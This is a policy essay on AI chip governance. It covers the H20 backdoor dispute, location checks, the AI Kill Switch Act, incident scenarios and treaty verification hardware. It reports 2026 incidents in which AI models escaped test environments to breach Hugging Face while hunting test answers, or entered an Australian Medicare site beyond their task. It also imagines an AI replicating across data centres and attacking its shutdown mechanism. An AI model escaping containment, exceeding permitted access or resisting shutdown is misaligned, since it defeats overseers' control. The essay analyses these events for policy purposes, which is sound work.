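On 31 July 2025, seventeen days after Nvidia announced that it could sell the H20 in China again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). A back door is a hidden way into a system.

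The regulator said it was concerned because US lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips, and because unnamed American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator published no evidence that the H20 had tracking or remote shutdown features. In *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, the German technology news site heise knew of no confirmation and questioned which experts the regulator meant.

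Nvidia immediately denied that its chips had back doors, and issued a denial in Chinese on 6 August, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025). In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argued that a built-in switch would help hackers, because anyone who gained control of it could shut down hospitals' scanners as easily as a smuggler's servers. It cited the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. It also compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

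Chinese criticism of the H20 continued after the denial. On 10 August, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said the chip was not advanced, environmentally friendly or safe, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media* (2025). Two days later, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that officials had been sending companies notices against using it, especially for government work.

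The episode helped opponents of a mandate, who had predicted that tracking would frighten buyers. A foreign government had now cited a bill that had not become law as a reason to distrust a chip with no known tracker in it. Five weeks later, ITI told congressional leaders that there were "strong indications" the Chip Security Act would make American chipmakers less competitive. The inquiry also gave Nvidia a commercial reason to speak out against built-in controls, since it was trying to win back Chinese customers at the time.

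But Beijing's reaction is weak evidence of how anyone else would behave. The controls target China, and its government wants companies to buy Chinese chips. The complaint about the H20's environmental record suggests that officials were looking for reasons to reject the chip, and they might well have found another reason without the bill.

Supporters reply that Nvidia was arguing against something they had not proposed. The CAIS Action Fund points out that a timing check does not let anyone slow a chip, switch it off or read its work, and that a chip moved to China would keep running as before. The fund also quotes Nvidia's statement that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

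Supporters are right that a location check does not need remote control. But Nvidia was defending optional features, not a legal requirement. Fears of remote shutdown also had some basis in the July 2025 version of the bill, which called for a study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips. Huizenga later dropped that study, so the opponents' argument led to a real change, even though their description of location checks was misleading.

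The bill would also let Commerce keep its own record of exported chips, so the fund overstates its case when it tells worried buyers that location data would stay with companies unless something went wrong.

### Would tracked chips sell worse outside China?

The lost-sales argument contains two claims. The first, that bans reduce Nvidia's sales in China, is true, though people disagree about whether the loss is worth it. The second is that tracking would reduce its sales in places such as Malaysia, Germany or the Gulf, and evidence for this is scarce. Flynn's examples are governments that are replacing American software or barring it from official use. They show a general distrust of American technology, but none involves a customer outside China turning down a chip over tracking.

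Supporters say that few buyers could switch to Huawei anyway, because it struggles to meet demand at home. That argument holds only while the shortage lasts. The CAIS Action Fund makes a more durable argument, that a government that cannot track chips will restrict sales to whole regions where smuggling is common, which would lose more sales than a check would. In November 2026 BIS required licences for five countries, citing their risk of diversion. The fund's prediction has held up better than most in this debate. But tracking might not have spared those countries, because Washington was also worried about Chinese companies renting chips there.

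### Evidence that could settle the argument

Nvidia's plan to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory should help test ITI's warning about lost sales, because it covers foreign neoclouds but not other foreign buyers. The warning will look justified if neoclouds order fewer Nvidia chips and more Chinese ones while other buyers' orders stay the same, but it will be much weaker if neoclouds complain and keep ordering. Analysts would have to account for the new limits on Chinese customers, which affect neoclouds at the same time.

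The price of smuggled chips in China would show whether location checks make smuggling harder. Supporters should expect the premium over the normal price to rise once checks begin. If the premium stays the same while the chips remain easy to find, smugglers are probably evading the checks, as CSET's researchers fear. A falling premium would be harder to interpret, because legal H200 sales or better Chinese chips could also cause one.

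Chinese purchases of the H200 could test whether the controls have created a lasting rival to Nvidia. The lack of sales in early 2026 is weak evidence of what Chinese developers prefer, because Beijing discourages them from buying American chips. Sales would be informative if both governments let Chinese companies choose freely. If most of those companies then chose Huawei, opponents would be right about substitution.

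Researchers could also repeat CNAS's count of Chinese models. If most leading Chinese models released in 2027 were trained on domestic hardware and still keep up with American ones, stopping smuggled Nvidia chips will matter much less. If Chinese developers keep missing their release dates because they lack Nvidia chips, as some did after the November rule, supporters will have good reason to say that the controls work and deserve better enforcement.

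## Would a major AI incident lead to requirements on chips?

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computer systems. Governments and companies responded with plans for incident reports, better containment and powers to shut models down, but not for rules on chips. The companies responsible could already stop their own models, so nobody needed a special hardware feature to do it. The Chip Security Act would not have helped, because it covers chips that leave the United States, not those American developers use at home.

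A worse incident could lead to chip requirements if it involved chips that the authorities could not find or switch off. An attack run on smuggled chips would help the case for location checks, while an AI system out of control in many data centres would help the case for usage reporting or remote shutdown.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the models accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of changes to public models. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to POLITICO's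 *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

OpenAI then slowed down twice. On 18 August it paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) covered the second pause, which lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

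During that pause, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company had cut its frontier training off from the live internet and built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These steps were voluntary and required no change to OpenAI's chips. A government that wanted the same result could order other developers to build similar systems.

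The incident with the largest political effect did little direct damage. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files. The government learned of it only in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

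On 10 November Albanese's government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. The regulator could penalise companies that break security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Officials are also considering a new offence for AI developers that fail to take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) also describes a regulator and a duty to report.

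The official inquiry, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, has chapters on reporting, criminal law, cooperation with AI companies and the government's own cyber defences, but none on chips. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) mentions a suggestion that laws due from 2027 might tighten oversight of data centres, which is the closest Australia came to regulating computing power. Australia has no large AI chipmaker to regulate, but it could set conditions for data centres within its borders.

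On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, during testing, unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the discovery posed no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government first, and they withheld the methods and the names of the algorithms. The main response has been to speed up the move to newer encryption standards, and both companies now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027.

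The discovery could still matter for chip rules because a location check relies on a digital signature from the chip. If the weaknesses affect the kind of signature that AI chips use, a smuggler might eventually be able to forge a chip's reply. Nobody outside the companies and a few governments can judge yet whether those signatures are affected. This uncertainty is a good reason to write any location requirement so that Commerce can change the cryptography later.

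### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main American proposal linked to these incidents is the AI Kill Switch Act. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. But their draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The incident therefore became a new argument for an existing proposal, as John Kingdon's theory of policy windows predicts.

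The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI providers to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. Providers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a company to act, and the company would have to obey while it appealed. Fines for defying an order could reach $20 million a day.

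One of the bill's milder steps is to reduce a model's "compute allocation", the computing power it gets. A provider can do that with the software that already assigns jobs to its chips, so the bill regulates how companies use computing power without setting requirements for the hardware.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill would cover a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and its provider earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this exclusion might apply to the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which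 the models had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a reasonable case that the exclusion applies.

The bill was still in committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, and in January he will join the House Democratic leadership, which will set the chamber's agenda. If another American model gets out of control in 2027, Congress will already have this bill and a senior sponsor to promote it, so legislators will probably consider it before new features for chips.

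Two other bills show how wide the range of options already is. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced a month before the Hugging Face disclosure, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. A section-by-section summary of the bill (2026) cites AI executives' warnings about job losses as part of the justification. A halt on building would limit how much computing power developers could add, but the chips already installed would keep running.

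Progress was slow. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

### How the remedy depends on the incident

The incidents of 2026 all involved American developers that cooperated once they knew about the problem. Four hypothetical incidents would test the case for chip requirements in different ways.

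| Incident | Would a location check help? | Would usage limits or remote shutdown help? | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with a Chinese open-weight model | Only if diverted chips helped to train it | Slightly, because the attacker may need few chips | Checks on cloud customers; stronger defences |
| Attack run on diverted chips | Yes, before the attack | Yes, if the chips still accept orders | Location checks; action against smugglers |
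| Theft of model weights | Only afterwards, by making it harder to obtain chips to run the model | Possibly, on the thief's chips | Better security at the developer |
| Loss of control across data centres | Partly, by showing where chips are | Yes | Shutdown by data centre operators, with remote shutdown as a backup |

### Misuse of a Chinese open-weight model

Suppose criminals used a free Chinese model to attack American hospitals. They could download the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and run it on chips they owned or rented. The developer could not take the model back. A location check would not reveal the misuse if the chips were where their owner was supposed to have them, such as in Ohio.

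Limits on large clusters would not help much either, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters and needs about 671 gigabytes of memory in its released format. It fits on one server with eight Nvidia H200s, which has about 1,128 gigabytes. The attackers might want several servers, but that would still be far below the November rule's threshold for remote access, which is about 760 H100s.

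The AI Kill Switch Act probably would not cover this case either. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for renting a chip, the Act's $100 million threshold would buy 50 million chip hours, about 18 times what V3's final training run used. A newer Chinese model might exceed that threshold, but its developer would also have to offer it as a service and earn $500 million a year from it. Even then, an order to the developer would not affect copies on other people's computers.

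Politicians might still connect the attack to chips by asking which chips the developer had used to train the model. If they were smuggled Nvidia chips, supporters of the Chip Security Act could argue strongly that tracking could have delayed the model. If the developer had bought or rented them legally, the incident would strengthen the case for tighter sales and rental rules. But the recommendations in the House Homeland Security Committee's November 2026 report on Chinese models had no heading on chips, which suggests that lawmakers worried about such models tend to consider other measures first.

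### An attack run on diverted chips

The Chip Security Act best fits an incident in which investigators trace an attack on a power grid to a cluster in China whose export papers place it in Malaysia. With regular location checks, the chips would have responded too slowly or stopped responding as soon as someone moved them. The seller would then have had a reason to alert the Commerce Department, possibly months before the attack.

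But the location check would not have stopped the chips from working. Critics would say the act was too weak, and some would call for remote disabling. Others would point out that the attackers could have rented chips instead of smuggling them, which no location check would detect.

It would also be hard to prove in public which chips the attackers had used. A victim sees network traffic, which may have passed through computers in several countries, and nothing in that traffic identifies the processor the attackers used. The proof would have to come from seized servers, an informant or an intelligence agency. Supporters of chip requirements would probably cite secret evidence and Nvidia would deny it, much as happened with the reports that DeepSeek used banned Blackwell chips.

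### Theft of model weights

A stolen model is a file, and one the size of V3 would fit on a single portable drive. If spies copied the weights of an American company's best model, the chips in its data centre would not move, so a location check would not detect the theft. The direct remedy is better security at the company, including limits on which employees can copy the weights and how much data can leave the building.

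Some chips can help protect a company's secrets. Nvidia's H100 supports confidential computing, which encrypts data travelling to and from the chip and blocks outside access to the data while the chip processes it. A law could require AI developers to use such features for their most capable models. But this would not be a chip governance requirement in the usual sense, because the government would not learn where chips are or how anyone uses them.

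The theft could still increase support for location checks. Thieves need chips to run a stolen model, and a foreign government would need many chips to run thousands of copies at once. Supporters of export controls could argue that limiting China's chips matters more once China has the model. That argument is reasonable, although even a small number of copies could do serious damage.

### Loss of control across data centres

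The strongest case for technical limits on chips would come from an AI system that copied itself into several companies' data centres and kept running after its developer tried to stop it. The developer's shutdown system would reach only the copies on the developer's own computers.

The authorities would first have to find the rest of the chips running the system. A list of chip locations would help them work out which sites to contact, but not which chips there were involved. Usage reports would help more, because a cluster that was suddenly busy with work no customer had ordered would stand out. The operators could then disconnect those machines or cut their power. In a cooperative country with competent operators, that might be enough without a switch inside the chip.

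Remote shutdown would let the manufacturer disable chips directly if an operator refused to, could not be reached or did not know that its machines were affected. But a system able to break into several companies' networks might also attack the shutdown mechanism or use it to disable the wrong machines. A broad shutdown order could also stop hospitals and power companies from using their own computers. Even the AI Kill Switch Act, which involves no chip feature, directs the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

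Congress is poorly prepared for this case. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act no longer even requires Commerce to study such controls. Foster's planned bill on operating licences comes closest to a remedy, because a chip could lose its licence under it.

### The chips already in use

A law passed after an incident would mostly affect future chips, because nobody can add a new circuit to the millions of data-centre chips Nvidia has already sold. New hardware would probably spread slowly, judging by how long airlines waited for equipment that sends distress signals.

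New software can make some existing chips comply with a new requirement. The H100, for example, might need only an update to allow timing checks. But an owner who bought smuggled chips would have no reason to install the update, so the requirement could do little about chips that smugglers have already moved to China.

A remote switch is harder to add later than a location check, because it would need hardware protection to stop an unwilling owner from removing it. For older chips, the government would have to rely on data centre operators, or bar Nvidia from selling new chips to customers who would not update or account for their old ones. This favours acting before a disaster, since requirements on chips sold in 2027 would still be useful in 2030. A new hardware rule introduced after a disaster would probably not provide protection quickly.

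### What the public wants

Surveys found broad support for AI regulation before the incidents of 2026. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults, 58% said they worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far (*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 for a study with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and security think tank. It asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Four fifths chose the rules, and 9% chose speed. The wording may have increased support for the rules, because few people want to oppose safety and data security.

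Neither survey included questions about chips, and both were conducted too early to measure any effect of the 2026 breaches. Together they suggest that the public would be receptive to a politician who called for new rules after an incident. They don't show which rules people would want, and most voters have probably never heard of location verification, so the choice of rules would fall largely to the legislators, companies and researchers who already have proposals.

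By the autumn of 2026, broad support had also existed for at least two years without producing a strong federal law. To change that, an incident would have to make voters care enough to punish inaction, and these questions did not measure how strongly voters cared.

### Would a warning lead to strong rules?

Some people who worry about AI hope that a limited disaster will persuade governments to act before a larger one. In the Australian review, PM&C similarly describes the Medicare breach as a "galvanising opportunity" to fix weaknesses before a larger incident. The government announced its plan less than two months after the breach became public, but it has yet to pass the laws. It was also regulating a foreign company, whereas American politicians would have to impose costs on some of their own country's most valuable firms.

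Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued against waiting for such a moment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He cited a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room. Three quarters of people sitting alone reported it, compared with a tenth of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. In his view, a fire alarm works because it makes leaving socially acceptable, and no event in AI will make it socially acceptable to take the danger seriously.

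Events in 2026 partly contradict Yudkowsky. OpenAI stopped some of its own training twice, and members of both parties sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. But the pauses were short, and the bill was still in committee four months later. He was also writing about whether people would recognise that very powerful AI was near, which is harder than responding to a hacked website.

Other writers expect a shock to make the government work more closely with AI developers instead of restraining them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would recognize the power of AI and have some form of government project to build it by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was desirable because he expected private companies to fail to protect their secrets from China.

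*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, describes a similar reaction. China steals an American company's model, and the White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to the company's security team and approving cyberattacks on its Chinese rival. Later, a leaked memo reveals that a newer model may be working against its makers. The public is furious, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. The story has two endings, one in which the committee slows down and one in which it keeps racing because China is close behind.

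The story is useful for distinguishing two reactions, though it is not evidence of which is more likely. The theft makes AI look like a weapon that a rival has taken, so the government tries to protect and use it. The memo makes the American system look dangerous, so slowing down becomes a serious option. Deborah Stone's theory that the remedy depends on who gets the blame would predict this difference.

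Some information was already kept secret in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their cryptographic methods, with good reason, since publishing them could have helped attackers. The Australian government at first released only its review's recommendations and published the full report later. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information laws. The exemption could encourage honest reporting, but would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an incident called for stronger rules.

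A race with China would hurt the prospects of some chip requirements more than others. Location checks on exported chips would mainly burden a rival and its suppliers, so a government intent on winning could support them while removing limits at home. Usage limits and remote shutdown would be much harder to pass during a race if they also applied to American data centres, yet these measures would help most if the dangerous system were American. They would probably pass only after an incident that voters blamed on an American developer, or under an agreement in which China accepted similar limits.

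## Could US–China talks lead to chips built for verification?

China and the United States talk regularly about AI, but they are not known to be negotiating any limit that chips could help verify. Their officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI, and their leaders have raised it at several summits since. None of the main outcomes the two governments have announced mentions counting or inspecting chips.

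A treaty that limited AI training would need a way to find out what large clusters of chips were doing. Verification-ready hardware means chips or data-centre equipment built so that other parties can check compliance with an AI agreement. Even if designers started in 2027, such chips would probably not make up most of the world's supply until the early 2030s. A treaty signed sooner would have to rely on devices added to existing data centres, and on inspectors, informants and spies.

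### What the two governments have discussed

| Meeting | Outcome on AI | What came up about chips |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 (officials) | No agreement | Chinese complaints about US restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 (Biden and Xi) | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | A general dispute over US technology limits |
| Busan, October 2025 (Trump and Xi) | No agreement | Nvidia's sales in China, but not Blackwell, according to Trump |
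| Beijing, May 2026 (Trump and Xi) | Talks on guardrails, nothing signed | Licensed chips still not shipping four months later |
| Washington, September 2026 (Trump and Xi) | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Nothing announced |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 (Trump and Xi) | Human involvement in military decisions, according to the US Treasury secretary | Friction over new US limits |

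Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, was sceptical before the September summit because the May one had led to so little. The September summit did produce an AI dialogue and an incident channel, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists seventh of the eight. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but valued the new working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating.

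Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the talks would cover ways of testing advanced models before release. That is the closest the talks have come to verification, because governments that compare tests may eventually agree on what to measure. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

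AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent announced that both presidents wanted humans involved in any major military action. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It says Xi called for AI to stay under human control and does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Better chips would not help much in verifying this promise or the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Both concern who gives an order, and a chip cannot show whether a general read the computer's advice before acting on it.

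### Britain's compact and OpenAI's limits

Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the prime minister is presenting Britain as an honest broker. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the compact would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

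The plan does not mention chips. Its independent experts would check whether companies manage their risks, which is easier than checking whether a rival government is hiding a data centre. The compact also depends on the United States and China, which have the most to hide. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both countries.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal on 30 November, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). AI developers would agree on a series of limits to how far models may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as the measure, which is based on how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity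 of 10 is about as unsure of the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

A limit on what AI models can do would still require checks on chips, because a developer could submit a weak model for testing and keep a stronger one back. To rule that out, an inspector would need to know what else the developer's chips had trained.

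### What a treaty would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into declared and undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors have to confirm that a country's developers trained their models as they claim and that the models meet the agreed rules. For undeclared computing, they have to make sure that known data centres are doing no other work and that there are no hidden ones.

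| What inspectors need to know | How hardware could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist | A register that starts at the factory, with a secret key in each chip | Chips sold before the register began |
| Where the chips are | Signed replies to a server at a known place | Chips that are offline or switched off |
| What the chips have done | Signed records made by the chip, or by a device that copies the traffic between chips | Both sides have to trust the recorder |
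| Whether a training run stayed below a limit | Fingerprints of the model, and a repeat of small parts of the training | Work moved to chips that nobody declared |

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed fingerprinting models during training, and most of this research builds on that method. A developer could show inspectors hashes without openly handing over its model or data. A hash is a short code that anyone can calculate from a file but nobody can turn back into the file. The records could show how much computing a training run used, what kind of data went into it and how the finished model scored on tests, so the method could support many rules.

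Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a forbidden run used a share *f* of a country's chips and inspectors picked *n* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one of the guilty ones would be

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Suppose a country has a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a run. Inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would catch it about 95% of the time, provided each chip used in the run had saved a fingerprint. This holds only if the inspectors' list includes every chip, since they can't pick one they don't know about, so Shavit's plan also needs governments to track chips from the factory onwards.

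Shavit assumed that a government that cheats on a treaty would still want to appear compliant. A government willing to break the treaty openly could turn inspectors away, although the other parties would then at least know about the violation.

### How far the technology has come

Later researchers have mostly looked for ways to avoid relying on the chip alone. Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence: the chip's own security features, separate devices that would copy the traffic between chips, other devices that would measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying.

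Power readings can help check whether a data centre has declared all its heavy work. If the readings suggest that it did about 5 million chip hours of such work in a month, but its declared jobs add up to only 3 million, the operator needs to account for the other 2 million. The method is still rough, because researchers cannot yet predict accurately enough how much power a declared job should draw.

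Baker and colleagues believe that each of the six methods could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, since they need little new technology. The chip features and monitoring devices will probably be vulnerable to cheating until researchers make much more progress.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reaches a similar result by rating each mechanism on its readiness and its value to a treaty. The mechanisms governments could use today have limited value for a treaty, and most of the valuable ones still need research or are speculative.

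A more ambitious design puts a small "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip, inside a sealed case. The processor would store rules both sides had agreed on and could block forbidden work. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set out the idea for ARIA, a British government research agency, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), explains that the design would be made public because there may be no organisation that every country would trust to look deep into its AI programme.

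*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides must trust. This suits a treaty between rivals better than a feature inside a chip that one of them designed. Inspectors would still need ways to confirm that the recorded data matched the declared work.

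### What cheaper training does to compute limits

Many proposed rules depend on how much computing a training run uses. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains the usual approach, in which negotiators choose an amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible, then track enough chips to cover it. American rules have often set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

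Kaplan's December post is a problem for that figure. He disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were ahead of everyone else's at the time. A treaty that allowed any training run below 10²⁶ operations would not have restricted those models.

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a large training run might get 40% of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take about 69 million chip hours, or 30,000 H100s working for a little over three months. Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing a cluster of that size.

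Better methods keep reducing the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years, which 900 H100s could manage in three months. Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods for work that uses thousands of chips over several months. Within about two years, developers could therefore reach a level of ability that a limit was meant to prevent while using too little computing for inspectors to detect.

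Chips already smuggled to China make this worse. By Epoch AI's median estimate of how much computing power has been smuggled there, a hidden site with 5% of it could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three months. Shavit acknowledged that his system could miss runs small enough to complete on untracked chips.

Limits on computing would still slow anyone trying to build the most capable model, because a developer with ten times the chips can use the same improved methods at a larger scale. Kaplan himself called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But a treaty would need a computing limit that officials could lower quickly, and tests of what models can do. It might even need rules on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a developer that works out forbidden methods on a small secret cluster and then uses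 them in a large, monitored one. Software could search the monitored run's code for undeclared methods. Companies would probably resist this more than any check on their chips, since their methods are among their most valuable secrets.

### How long would the hardware take?

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine ways to verify where exported chips are, who has them and what the chips are being used for, considering only methods that governments could introduce in about a year. They add that the same methods could help monitor a future international agreement.

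New features inside the chip would take much longer. A leading chip usually takes about three years to go from early design to mass production, so a feature specified in 2027 would reach customers around 2030. The security research might take longer than the manufacturing, because the feature has to withstand government hackers with physical access to the chip in a laboratory.

The older chips, which inspectors couldn't check, would then have to become a small share of total computing power. Cloud companies typically expect their servers to last five or six years, but the older chips' share would shrink mainly because new chips were added, not because old ones wore out. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was growing about 2.3-fold a year. If that continued, and every new chip had the feature from 2030, the older chips would provide at most 43% of the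 total after one year, 19% after two and 8% by 2033.

Even as a small share of a much larger total, old chips would still be numerous, and a country that wanted to cheat would keep them running. Huawei's chips would also need an equivalent feature. Equipment that technicians can attach to existing machines is therefore more promising than chips built for verification for any treaty signed this decade. Baker and colleagues think some of the traffic recorders and power meters could work this way, though the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip.

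### Build first or agree first?

Those who want to build the hardware first worry mainly about time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that some of the research has to happen in sequence, so more money later cannot make up for a late start. Baker and colleagues add that a crisis can make rivals cooperate quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. If negotiators met after an AI disaster without tested equipment, they might have to accept a treaty nobody could check or go without one.

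There are three arguments for negotiating an agreement before building the verification device. Nvidia has little commercial reason to build a device that lets Chinese officials audit American data centres. Engineers also don't know what to build until negotiators choose a rule, because a ban on training runs above a certain size needs different records from a rule about testing models before release. Finally, China is unlikely to trust a device that American engineers finished before Chinese officials saw the plans.

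Governments could fund verification hardware without waiting for a treaty. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a US defence contract with Nvidia to design it, and the government could force the company to put that work ahead of other work. ARIA has already funded the guarantee processor on a small scale, paying for design studies, but equipping millions of chips would cost far more.

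### What nuclear arms control suggests

Nuclear history gives each side some support. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit long-range missiles in 1972 and checked compliance mainly with spy satellites, which both had already built in the 1960s for other reasons. The agreement limited missile launchers rather than warheads, largely because satellites could count only the launchers.

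The ban on nuclear tests followed a similar pattern. In 1958 scientists from both blocs designed a network of monitoring stations, but their governments could not agree on how many inspections of suspicious tremors to allow. The 1963 treaty therefore left out underground tests and banned only tests that each country could detect from outside the other's territory. By then, the prospect of a ban had persuaded the Pentagon to pay for a worldwide network of seismographs, years before negotiations produced a complete ban.

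With the 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles, the agreement came before the verification equipment. American inspectors installed an X-ray scanner outside a Soviet missile factory only after the treaty had taken effect, because they could not have known earlier that they would need to tell a permitted missile from a banned one.

Good verification equipment does not always lead to a treaty. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and international experts developed instruments to confirm that a container held weapons plutonium without revealing how the weapon worked. The technical work went well, but relations cooled and the governments never used the instruments.

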